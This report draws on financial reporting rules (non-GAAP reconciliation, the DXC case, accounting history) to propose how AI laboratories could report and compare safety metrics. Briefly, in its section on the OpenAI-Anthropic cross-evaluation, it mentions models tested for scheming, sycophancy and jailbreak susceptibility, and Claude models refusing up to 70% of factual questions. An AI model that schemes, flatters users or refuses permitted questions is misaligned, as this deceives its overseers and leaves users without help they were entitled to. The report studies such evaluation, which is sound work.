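A company can change its own measure more freely than its accounting method, because it doesn't have to show that the new version is preferable. But if it adjusts for a cost this year and did not adjust for similar costs before, the SEC staff consider that the measure could mislead unless the company discloses the change and gives its reasons (Question 100.02 of the staff's guidance). If the change is significant, the company may also have to "recast prior measures to conform to the current presentation". Topic 250 has similar requirements for a change of accounting method, but recasting there does not depend on the size of the change.

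Deloitte's *Consistency of Non-GAAP Measures* shows how an adjustment that looks reasonable in each of two periods can be unfair over both. A company expects to lose a lawsuit, records the expected cost, and excludes it from adjusted earnings. Later it settles for less and records the difference as a gain. If it includes that gain in adjusted earnings after excluding the cost, the measure shows only the favorable part of the lawsuit. Deloitte therefore advises companies to write down in advance how they calculate each measure and to apply that policy to every period they show.

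When the staff object to a measure, they expect the company to correct it the next time it appears, with no transition period, and to adjust the comparable past periods as well. According to Cravath, the staff had not so far insisted that companies reissue earlier announcements. A laboratory could do the same by correcting the older models' scores in its next system card and leaving the old cards online with a note.

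### Metrics with no GAAP equivalent

Many numbers that investors follow have no counterpart in a company's accounts. GAAP does not define a daily active user, for example, so a social media company has nothing to reconcile its user count with. The 2003 rules don't cover such operating and statistical measures. The SEC published separate guidance on them in the Federal Register (2020), with examples that include subscriber numbers, staff turnover, energy use and the number of data breaches.

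This guidance fits safety scores better than Regulation G does, because most safety scores have no official counterpart either. The SEC generally expects a company to publish such a metric with a clear definition, the method of calculation, the reason it is useful to investors, and how managers use it. The company should also consider whether readers need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the number. For a safety score, these would include the error rates of an AI grader.

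If the company changes the method, it should consider disclosing how the new calculation differs, why it made the change, and how the change affects both the current and the earlier figures. It should also consider recasting the earlier figures. All of this applies "to the extent material".

Anthropic's May 2026 system card meets part of this standard, because it describes the new version of its harmful-request test and gives a new result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To show the full effect of the change, it would also have needed to print the old and new rates together and state how much of the 1.2-point rise in harmful answers came from the additional policy area, the new grader and any other changes. The later note gives "routine evaluation updates" as a reason but doesn't quantify their effect.

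The guidance also reminds companies to keep effective controls over how they collect and process these numbers. Weak controls led to one of the SEC's clearest cases on non-GAAP figures.

### How a reconciliation can add up and still mislead

DXC Technology, an IT services company formed through a merger in 2017, published adjusted earnings that left out "transaction, separation and integration-related" costs. It described these as the costs of planning, financing and advice for the merger and similar deals. From 2018 to early 2020, it also put ordinary expenses into this category.

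The largest item described in the SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023) is the cost of moving a data centre, more than $38 million over six quarters. DXC treated the move as part of combining the two merged businesses, but it would have had to move anyway because, before the merger, the landlord had refused to renew the lease. DXC also excluded some audit fees, the cost of adopting a new accounting standard, and part of a legal settlement with a former executive.

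The SEC found that DXC had been negligent, not that it had planned to deceive. DXC had circulated several drafts of a policy on non-GAAP measures but never adopted one. Its business units proposed costs for exclusion, and a planning department approved them without consistently recording why. The planning department thought the controller's office would check the costs against DXC's public description, while the controller's office thought the planning department had already vetted them. In successive quarters, an assistant controller questioned tens of millions of dollars of costs and did not get the necessary documents, but DXC still published the results.

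DXC overstated its adjusted net income in three quarters by at least $29 million, $30 million and $24 million, about 5% each time. The SEC (2023) announced that DXC had agreed to pay an $8 million penalty and adopt a proper policy, without admitting or denying the findings.

An outside reader could not have found the problem by checking the arithmetic, because the total still adds up when a cost is moved from one line to another. Safety reports have the same weakness. A laboratory might disclose that it removed 3% of a test's tasks because of "technical faults". If different employees decide what counts as a fault, and nobody compares their decisions with the published description, some ordinary failures may be removed too. A written rule and a saved reason for each removal would let an auditor check the removals.

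Auditors do not normally check US companies' non-GAAP measures to the same standard as the accounts. KPMG notes that these measures come under companies' broader disclosure controls, not their internal control over financial reporting.

International rules are about to become stricter on this point. IFRS 18, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in April 2024, takes effect for financial years starting in 2027 or later. It covers "management-defined performance measures", which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public statements to convey its managers' view of its overall financial performance. A company must put all of these in a single audited note to its accounts. There it must explain how it calculates each measure, reconcile the measure with the nearest official subtotal, and give the tax effect of every adjustment. If the company changes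 a measure, it must explain why and restate the comparative figures unless that is impracticable.

IFRS 18 doesn't cover everything that companies call performance. The note excludes customer numbers and free cash flow because they are not subtotals of income and expenses. The standard also doesn't apply to US companies that report under GAAP. The SEC may loosen its requirements for those companies. In January 2026 it invited comments on reforming Regulation S-K, which contains Item 10(e). According to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026), the SEC is most interested in specific suggestions for cutting immaterial disclosures.

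### Which abuses fell and which moved

The 2003 rules made companies somewhat more careful. Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, found that companies afterwards excluded special and other items slightly less often and in smaller amounts. Companies' own figures also became modestly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, and fewer companies put non-GAAP earnings in their press releases.

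The rules may also have had a drawback. Heflin and Hsu found that share prices became less closely related to the gap between reported earnings and forecasts. One explanation is that investors learned less from the reported figures, perhaps because some companies had stopped publishing useful figures along with misleading ones.

Researchers judge the quality of exclusions by checking whether the costs that companies exclude this year predict lower operating profits in later years. If they do, some of those costs were recurring, because a true one-off cost has no bearing on later profits. By this test, exclusions as a whole improved after the SEC intervened, but "special items", the category for unusual events such as restructuring, got worse. Managers seem to have moved ordinary costs into the category that was easiest to defend. DXC's data centre is a later example, although the SEC did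 not find that DXC did this on purpose.

These comparisons of results before and after 2003 can't isolate the effect of reconciliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced many other reforms at the same time, and the scandals had made investors and auditors more suspicious. Companies might have become more cautious even without Regulation G.

Disputes over non-GAAP figures have continued for more than two decades. The figures were still one of the two most frequent topics in the SEC staff's letters to companies in the year to June 2025, according to EY (2025). Thomson Reuters' *SEC Officials We Are Not Done Talking About Non-GAAP Measures* reports that in December 2025 Heather Rosenberger, chief accountant of the SEC division that reviews company filings, said the staff were not yet ready to stop talking about them. The number of letters partly reflects what the staff choose to examine, so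 it doesn't measure how much abuse there is.

Many of the disagreements are about what counts as normal. According to the National Law Review, an exchange between the SEC and the chipmaker Nvidia is part of a pattern in which SEC staff question companies that exclude the cost of writing down unsold stock. The staff generally see such losses as an ordinary risk of selling products, even when a tariff or a change in regulation triggers them. AI laboratories can expect the same argument over failures caused by a new kind of jailbreak, because facing new jailbreaks is an ordinary part of running a public AI model.

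If AI laboratories had to reconcile their own scores with a standard one, they would most likely make fewer and smaller exclusions and hide some of the remaining problems in whichever line of the reconciliation had the vaguest name. A standard for AI would need to define the permitted lines and limit the size of any line called "other".

### A reconciliation for a harmful-answer rate

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model gives harmful answers to 1.0% of test prompts, while the standard version of the test gives a rate of 3.2%. The laboratory's version leaves out one category of prompts, uses its own grader, and leaves on an external filter that blocks some requests. The published reconciliation, shown below, would start from the standard figure, as the SEC's staff require.

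| | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard rate | 3.2% |
| Adding the outside filter | −1.0 |
| Using the laboratory's grader | −0.5 |
| Leaving out one category | −0.7 |
| Laboratory's own rate | 1.0% |

A reader can now see how much of the low rate comes from the filter, which may really protect customers, and how much comes from the grader and the missing category, which don't protect anyone. Someone worried about theft of the model's weights would add back the filter's one percentage point. The reconciliation can also change how laboratories rank. A rival that reports 2.0% appears to have twice this laboratory's rate, but if the rival's standard rate is 2.4%, it does better on the common test.

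The size of each step in an AI reconciliation depends on the order of the steps, because they interact, as METR's changes of tasks and harness did. Order makes no difference in an accounting reconciliation, where the factory closure costs $25 million whether the company adds it back before or after the share awards.

Suppose a tenth of the prompts in the standard test belong to a category that the laboratory leaves out. With the filter on and the laboratory's grader, the model fails on 8% of the prompts in that category and 1% of the rest, so restoring the category raises the overall failure rate from 1.0% to 1.7%. With the filter off and the standard grader, the model fails on 12.2% of the category and 2.2% of the rest. Restoring the category then raises the overall rate from 2.2% to 3.2%, which adds 1.0 percentage points instead of 0.7.

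The next table starts from the laboratory's 1.0% and shows the same three changes made in two different orders. The last column adds up the results of making each change separately to the laboratory's own setup.

| Change | Category, then grader, then filter | Filter, then grader, then category | Each change tried alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the category | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Using the standard grader | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
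| Switching off the filter | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Final rate | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Both orders end at the right figure, but they attribute different effects to the filter. In this example, the order that credits the filter with 1.0 points also makes the missing category look small, so a laboratory that wanted to emphasise its filter or play down its missing category would choose that order. The separate trials miss 0.6 points because they leave out the harmful answers that appear only when two or more changes combine.

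The standard should therefore fix the order, and the laboratory should run the test at every stage instead of estimating the steps. The laboratory could instead average each step over all possible orders, which in this example gives 0.85 points for the category, 0.55 for the grader and 0.80 for the filter (assuming a rate of 2.4% with the category restored, the filter off and the laboratory's grader). The averages don't depend on any one order, but they require results for all eight combinations of settings. Ten changes would require 1,024 results. With a fixed order, the laboratory needs only one more result than the number of changes.

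Reconciling the figures takes little work in this case. The laboratory can run all 10,000 prompts once with the filter on and once with it off, then have both graders mark both sets of answers. It can exclude the category afterwards by ignoring those prompts, which gives it every figure in both tables. A change of harness, tools or reasoning effort would take more work.

The SEC estimated in 2003 that a reconciliation would take a junior accountant half an hour. A company already has both figures in its books, but a laboratory may have to run an extra test to get the standard figure, so it makes sense to require reconciliations only for a few headline metrics.

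Small tests also make the lines of the reconciliation unreliable. If the standard test had only 500 prompts, the half point attributed to the grader would come from two or three answers. Each line needs its own confidence interval, and a laboratory should combine lines that are too small to measure.

Publishing the steps could also help attackers. Anyone who knew that the missing category made up a tenth of the prompts could work out that the model fails on 8% of it, and could then target that category. A determined attacker would probably find this out by trying, so for most categories the reader's interest in knowing outweighs the risk. For the most dangerous categories, such as biological weapons, a laboratory could give the amounts to an auditor and publish only the combined total.

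### When there is no standard figure

The worked example assumes a standard rate of 3.2%, but most safety metrics have no agreed standard. There is no official set of harmful prompts, no official grader, and no accepted rule on whether to test with filters on. Regulation G worked because GAAP already existed. Without a similar standard for safety metrics, a laboratory would have to choose its own reference figure, and could choose one close to the figure its own method produces.

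Accounting does offer an example of a standard set outside GAAP. Property companies often report "funds from operations", which leaves out depreciation on buildings because buildings may hold their value. Nareit, the industry's trade association, defines this measure. The SEC staff accept Nareit's definition as it stood on 17 May 2016, and a company can use a different version if it follows the rules on adjustments. The date matters because Nareit has revised its definition, so two companies citing "the Nareit definition" could otherwise mean different things.

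An AI standard could begin in the same way, with a dated version of a public test that at least several laboratories already run. It would not have to be the best test available, because a reference figure is useful if every laboratory calculates it identically. A laboratory that considers it a poor measure can publish its own figure beside it and explain the difference. Whoever maintained the standard would have to replace the test regularly, since models may train on it and laboratories may tune their models to it. They would also have to decide how to treat safeguards that only some developers use.

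Free cash flow is closer to most safety metrics today because it has no uniform definition. Companies usually calculate it as cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment. Each time a company uses it, the SEC's staff ask for a clear description of the calculation and a reconciliation. Even where two laboratories' harmful-answer rates have no common reference, each laboratory can describe its calculation and reconcile its own figures with one another. Anthropic already publishes rates with and without the claude.ai system prompt, which amounts to a one-step reconciliation.

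Even without a standard figure, laboratories can follow the 2020 guidance by defining their metric and disclosing every change to it, along with the reason for the change and its effect. For a reader who follows one laboratory over time, this is nearly as good as a full reconciliation, and laboratories could start with their next system cards.

It does much less for comparisons between laboratories, because it only applies when something changes. Suppose the laboratory in the worked example had left out the same category since its first model. It would have no change to disclose, and its rate would stay at 1.0% in every report. The laboratory might mention the missing category in its definition, but it would not have to measure how much the omission changes the rate. A reader would learn about the 0.7-point difference only if the laboratory had to compare its figure with one that included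 the category.

Laboratories should therefore disclose changes to every metric as a minimum, and add a reconciliation wherever a fixed public test measures roughly the same thing. Where no such test exists, they can at least publish results for the categories and settings they leave out of the headline figure. If two laboratories did this for the same categories, outsiders would have much of what they need to calculate a common figure themselves, although differences between the two laboratories' graders would still affect the comparison until one grader scored both sets of answers.

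## Comparing models from different laboratories

When a laboratory changes a grader, it can rerun its old model, but it can't make a rival do the same. Each laboratory chooses its own tests, keeps some of the prompts private, and knows best which settings suit its own models. Two system cards may contain hundreds of scores but no pair that a reader can compare directly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that even on a public benchmark, testers make so many choices that any two scores are hard to compare.

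### How much of the public record allows comparison

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked this on a large scale in *Evaluation Cards*. By June 2026 they had collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They gathered these through testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. Sources often use different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so they used a program to match the names and then group the results by model, benchmark and metric.

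| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

The basic settings are the temperature and the maximum output length. For tests of AI agents, they also include the harness, the test plan and its limits. Developers documented their own tests worst. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

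However, the audit covered only what was in the database. If a laboratory gave a setting in its system card but nobody copied it into the database, the setting counted as missing, so the 96.5% probably overstates how much laboratories withhold. The audit's documentation score has a similar weakness. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended information, but two thirds of the benchmarks lacked the automatically generated summary that supplies most of it. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary scored 93% and the rest scored 11%.

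The finding that scores often disagree is based on only about 900 pairs, those with results from more than one party. Of these, 7.2% showed a difference above the threshold. The 51.9% figure counts largely the same disagreements, 94 in all, but divides them by only the 181 groups in which several organisations had scores on the same metric. It can't be used to estimate how often a second tester would disagree about the other 98.2% of pairs.

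The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds it. The threshold is too loose for rare failures, since harmful-answer rates of 1% and 4% would count as agreeing. The program can also create a false disagreement by wrongly merging two different tests. In a check of 200 benchmark names, it was right 77.4% of the time.

Some of the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, which has 500 questions. Others may come from mistakes in matching scores to models. The database has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two testers may have tested different sizes.

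On safety benchmarks, only 0.8% of results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance because it mostly describes public benchmarks that anyone can run. System cards rely heavily on tests that outsiders can't repeat without the prompts, such as Anthropic's test of harmful requests and OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes later work on repeatable results by UK AISI and the group behind the audit.

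### When two laboratories test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. OpenAI used the same prompts and the same grader for all six models, which removes most of the mismatches that arise when comparing results from two system cards. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that the tests could run.

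| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all had perfect scores |
| Obeying the system prompt when a user pushes against it | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of the Claude models |
| Answering factual questions without browsing | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
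| Avoiding scheming (covertly working against instructions) | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

OpenAI warned that these were not "apples-to-apples comparisons". In the system prompt test, for example, OpenAI replayed to Claude difficult conversations that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude's narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better. If Claude had done worse than OpenAI's models on these conversations, that would have been much stronger evidence against it.

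In the jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions from areas that its own policies prohibit and disguised each in about 20 ways. One prompt asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective "in the past". The Claude models listed segregation laws, propaganda and other historical examples. OpenAI presented this as a failure, but another laboratory could reasonably treat it as an acceptable answer to a question about history.

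OpenAI's researchers also read many of the answers and concluded that grader errors caused most of the Claude models' apparent gap with o3 and o4-mini on this test. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. In one case, a landlord wanted to hide discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 gave lawful selection criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally, but the grader marked the answer as a failure.

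The ranking of models on factual questions depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes refusals. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 12 right, while another answers 90 and gets 40 right. A laboratory could honestly rank the first model higher because it makes 18 false statements rather than 50, or the second because it gives more than three times as many correct answers.

According to OpenAI's summary, Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models found o3 robust but pointed to problems with misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It is useful to have both laboratories' results because each looked for behaviour that the other might not have tested.

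The arrangement relies on rivals' goodwill, though. The month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The results are also out of date. When OpenAI published the results, it had already replaced the tested models with GPT-5 as its flagship, and both companies have released several generations since.

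### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes don't sell models, so they can test several laboratories' products without favouring their own. Since November 2024, ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan have worked together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their joint tests have aimed to improve methods rather than rank models. According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a single open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks in the first test. The second took place in February 2025, according to UK AISI.

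The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which two models attempted in English and eight other languages. Both people and two other models judged the results. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran a separate set of tests on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

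Seah and colleagues identify the tested models only as Model A and Model B, so nobody can use the results to choose between laboratories. Even if the models were named, the scoring rules would make them difficult to rank. In one type of task, a harmless request contains a hidden risk, such as a password in a file that the agent is supposed to post online. An agent fails if it leaks the password, refuses the task or can't use the tools. A model that leaks passwords can therefore get the same safety score as one that can't use the tools.

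The comparison of AI judges with people may also overstate the judges' accuracy, because the people could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Having people mark the answers before seeing any verdict would avoid this.

In July 2026 the network published guidance based on its experience, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using the same grader and scoring criteria for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. Testers should refine prompts on one set of questions and report the score from another, so that the prompts don't fit the final questions too closely. They should also compare early results with the developer's own scores and investigate large discrepancies.

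The guidance deals mainly with capability tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, and how models tend to behave, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Readers most need help comparing laboratories on these three kinds of test.

### Independent leaderboards

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that companies should hand over measurement of their models to outside auditors, as other high-stakes industries do. Independent leaderboards already do part of this. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which covered risks such as fraud, discrimination and violence. They did so because developers mostly reported a narrow selection of tests. They report that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used on leading models by March 2024.

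*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models' safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated these costs in July 2026 by testing four leading models under identical conditions. Cost is a good common unit because it means the same thing whether a developer relies on trained refusals or on a filter. But the estimate also depends on the testers' skill. An attacker who knows a cheaper method will spend less, and if the testers know one laboratory's defences better than the others', its model will look weaker.

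Leaderboards also change their tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests in its current index and 14 "legacy" tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Scores for two laboratories' models are therefore comparable only within one version of the index. The index measures knowledge, coding and science, so a high rank is not evidence that a model refuses harmful requests.

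### Grading against a reference model

MLCommons, a consortium that runs computing benchmarks, uses AILuminate to compare each system with a reference instead of publishing only a failure rate. The reference is made from the two safest "accessible" models it tested, meaning models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the scale.

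| Grade | Responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The test covers 12 kinds of hazard. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 for the official grade, which are kept private so that developers can't train directly on them. Of the first 15 systems graded, four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated Very Good and GPT-4o was rated Good.

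Broad grades stop readers from giving too much weight to tiny differences, but they also hide large ones. If the reference rate is 2%, a system that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 3% of the time are both graded Good, although the second fails three times as often. Two almost identical systems can also get different grades if they fall on either side of a boundary.

A system's relative grade can also change even if the system stays the same. If the reference rate is 2%, a system that fails 2.4% of the time is graded Good. If safer small models lower the reference rate to 1%, the same system is graded Fair. MLCommons would need to print the reference's version and failure rate beside every grade for readers to tell this from a real decline in safety.

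AILuminate grades whole systems, so its grades show the effect of safeguards. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were both graded Fair alone but Good with a filter on their output. However, the test uses single artificial prompts, so it can't detect a model that starts complying with harmful requests only after a long conversation. MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts and from errors by its AI graders.

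It has also not kept up with new models. In mid-2026 MLCommons still offered version 1.0 of the safety test, and the grades above belong to models from 2024. A newer test of jailbreaks was still a draft, although MLCommons had planned to finish it in early 2026. MLCommons found that all 39 models in the draft test did worse under attack than on ordinary prompts. But it did not name the models, and it described its graders' error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

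### What equal treatment does not solve

An outside tester usually tests a model through the same interface customers use. The developer can also switch off its filters and test versions without safety training. OpenAI needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Claude with fewer safeguards, and most outsiders don't have such an arrangement. A low score from an outside test of a dangerous capability may therefore reflect a filter rather than a lack of knowledge.

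Test results can also depend on which company runs the model. NAAIMES warns that different providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. If a tester gets one laboratory's model directly and another's through a cheap provider, any difference in the results may come from the providers rather than the models.

Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in ARC Prize's list of ARC-AGI-3 results, but behind it in the scores Faisal reported for the standard harness. The best check is to run both models in at least two harnesses and see whether the ranking stays the same.

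An AI grader may favour models from its own maker, because similar training may make their answers more familiar to it. This could explain the errors in the 2025 exchange and the GPT-4 grader's misjudgement of Claude 2.1. Both cases could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the graders weren't good at recognising Claude's style of declining requests. Testers can check for favouritism by having a grader from each laboratory mark both models' answers. The invented rates of harmful answers below show what favouritism might look like.

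| | Laboratory A's grader | Laboratory B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A's model | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Laboratory B's model | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Each grader ranks its own developer's model higher. A stricter grader would raise both models' rates, so strictness alone can't explain why the ranking reverses. To find out which grader is more accurate, people have to mark a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If both graders had ranked the same model higher, the ranking would be more believable, although they could still share a bias, such as favoring blunt refusals.

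### Reading two system cards side by side

Comparing models from different laboratories requires the same checks on definitions, versions, conditions and noise as comparing models from one laboratory. The reader also has to find something the two models have in common.

1. Decide what to compare. A customer needs scores for the product with its safeguards on, while someone worried about stolen weights needs scores without them.
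2. Look for an outside test that covers both models, and compare its results with each laboratory's own. If they match for one model but are much worse for the other, the outside setup may suit one model better.
3. List the tests that appear in both cards, and confirm that the versions and tasks are the same. A test in only one card may reveal a problem with that model, but it can't show which model is worse.
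4. For each shared test, write down the definition, grader, number of attempts, harness, reasoning setting and safeguards for both models. Mark each item as the same, different or not given.
5. Work out which model each difference favours.
6. Compare the remaining gap with the noise.
7. Keep the results separate. UK AISI advises evaluators to report each evaluation on its own, and a reader who adds them up has to invent the weights.

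Step 5 can make a comparison possible even when two laboratories test their models differently. Suppose both use the same prompts and equally accurate graders. Laboratory A tries each prompt ten times and gets at least one harmful answer on 3% of them. Laboratory B tries each prompt once and gets harmful answers on 5%. Extra attempts can only raise A's rate, so A's model would score about 3% or less on a single attempt. A's model therefore does better than B's despite the harder test, provided the gap is larger than the noise.

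If A's rate is 5% and B's is 3%, no ranking is possible. On a single attempt, A's model could have a rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%, depending on how its failures are spread over the prompts. A reader should reach the same conclusion in any of these cases:

- no test covers both models under the same definition
- a known difference in conditions favours the leading model and could account for its lead
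- a card leaves out a condition that could account for the lead
- different graders marked the two models, and nobody has checked their errors on both
- the gap is within the noise

When one model leads in some categories and the other leads in the rest, a reader can rank them within each category, but an overall ranking requires a reason to give some categories more weight than others.

Many real comparisons fail at step 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant broke the company's policy on sexual content in 19.4% of outputs on the Production Benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, run without a system prompt, gave harmful answers to 5.33% of requests. But OpenAI picked conversations that its existing models handled badly, while Anthropic used a different set of requests covering a wider range of policies. The nearly fourfold gap is therefore not evidence that Claude is safer, or that the two models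 are equally safe. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same prompts and have people check the grading.

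## Whether accounting standards made companies comparable

Investors in the 1920s struggled to compare company accounts, much as readers now struggle to compare system cards from rival laboratories. Each company chose what to report and how to calculate it. Accounting standards made accounts more informative and probably more comparable, but this took decades and depended heavily on enforcement.

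### How long it took

Before 1933 no federal body regulated what American companies told their shareholders. Companies usually published a balance sheet and a profit figure, but many left out their sales, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Status of GAAP*. A 1917 guide, *Uniform Accounting*, left most choices to accountants' judgement.

Criticism of companies' financial reporting grew from 1926, when the Harvard economist William Ripley attacked its poor quality and called for federal action, as Zeff (2021) describes in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*. George O. May, a senior partner at the accounting firm Price, Waterhouse, feared a government takeover of accounting. He got the accountants' professional institute to offer the New York Stock Exchange its help, but the exchange accepted only after the crash of October 1929.

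In 1932 a committee led by May proposed that listed companies tell shareholders, on request, which accounting methods they used, and then keep to them from year to year. The committee suggested five broad principles but did not want every company to use the same methods. It thought that, within wide limits, the exact rules were "relatively unimportant to the investor" who knew which ones a company followed. The exchange never adopted the proposal, which would have helped investors follow one company over time but not compare companies that used different methods.

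| Year | Step | What prompted it | Years after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933–1934 | Securities laws and the SEC | The crash | 4–5 |
| 1939 | Committee on Accounting Procedure starts issuing rulings | SEC pressure on accountants to settle on acceptable methods | 10 |
| 1959 | Accounting Principles Board | Complaints about piecemeal rulings that left too many methods in use | 30 |
| 1973 | FASB | Slow, divided work by part-time volunteers | 44 |
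| 2002 | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The Enron and WorldCom scandals | 73 |

By 1933 more than 90% of companies on the exchange already had independent audits, according to the SEC Historical Society, but auditors had few agreed rules to check the accounts against. The 1934 law let the SEC prescribe accounting methods, but the agency left most of that work to accountants. In 1937 its chief accountant, Carman Blough, conceded that "it is difficult to name many principles that are generally accepted".

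The SEC Historical Society's *Committee on Accounting Procedure* reports that the committee issued 51 bulletins in 20 years, most of which dealt with a single problem. Its successor, the Accounting Principles Board, did not issue its first opinion until November 1962. That opinion was seven paragraphs on depreciation, and the members' reservations were almost as long, according to the Society's *Accounting Principles Board*.

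FASB had seven full-time members, but companies could still put pressure on it. Zeff recounts that in 1995 opposition from industry and Congress forced it to drop a plan to make companies count employee stock options as an expense. It did not impose that requirement until 2004. In 1996 an association of financial executives proposed changes that the SEC saw as an attempt to give companies control of the board. The SEC's chairman threatened to stop recognising FASB's standards unless most trustees of its parent foundation represented the public interest, and the foundation complied, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board*.

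FASB relied on donations, mostly from accounting firms, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced them with a fee on companies that issue securities. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, which had largely policed themselves. The Transparency Policy Project calls the law's reforms of financial disclosure the most far-reaching since the 1930s.

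### What the 1934 law changed

Early studies found that the 1934 law had not changed companies' market values or made their shares easier to trade, and some economists concluded that it had done investors little good. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) looked instead at the three days around each earnings announcement. If earnings are informative, good news should raise the share price and bad news should lower it.

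Researchers compared companies that had published accounts without sales figures before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 with companies whose accounts had included them, so the law required more of the first group. After 1934, share prices reacted more strongly to a given amount of earnings news. The increase was larger among companies that had withheld sales figures, and in industries and states where the SEC enforced its rules more actively.

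Companies began disclosing sales gradually, but the stronger reaction to earnings appeared at once. Binz and Graham take this as a sign that other parts of the law, such as enforcement, mattered more than the sales figures. They measured how informative each company's earnings were, not how comparable companies had become, and they had no data on the law's full costs.

### How similar accounts are under one set of rules

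*The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability* (De Franco, Kothari and Verdi, 2011) measures comparability by treating accounting as a function that turns economic events into reported figures. Two companies' accounts are comparable if the same events would produce similar figures in both.

They use a company's share return as a rough measure of everything that happened to it in a quarter. From 16 quarters of data, they fit a line for each company:

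earnings = *α* + *β* × share return

Earnings are expressed as a percentage of the company's market value. Suppose *α* is 1% for two companies, but *β* is 0.02 for the first and 0.10 for the second. In a quarter when shares return 10%, the first company's line predicts earnings of 1.2% and the second's predicts 2.0%, a gap of 0.8 points. The researchers average this gap over the 16 quarters, and a smaller average means more comparable accounts.

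For randomly chosen pairs of companies, the average gap was 5.1% of market value and the median was 2.7%. All the companies were American, so large differences remained under a single national standard-setter. Some of these differences come from the businesses rather than the accounting, since the average gap was 2.7% between two banks but 4.2% between a bank and a manufacturer. The measure is also noisy, because share returns explained an average of only 12% of the variation in a company's earnings.

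When a company's comparability was one standard deviation higher, analysts' forecasts for it were about 23% more accurate and 27% less spread out. De Franco and colleagues caution that comparability may not be the cause. Innovative companies, for example, may be hard both to compare and to forecast. Analysts may also push the companies they follow to adopt more comparable methods.

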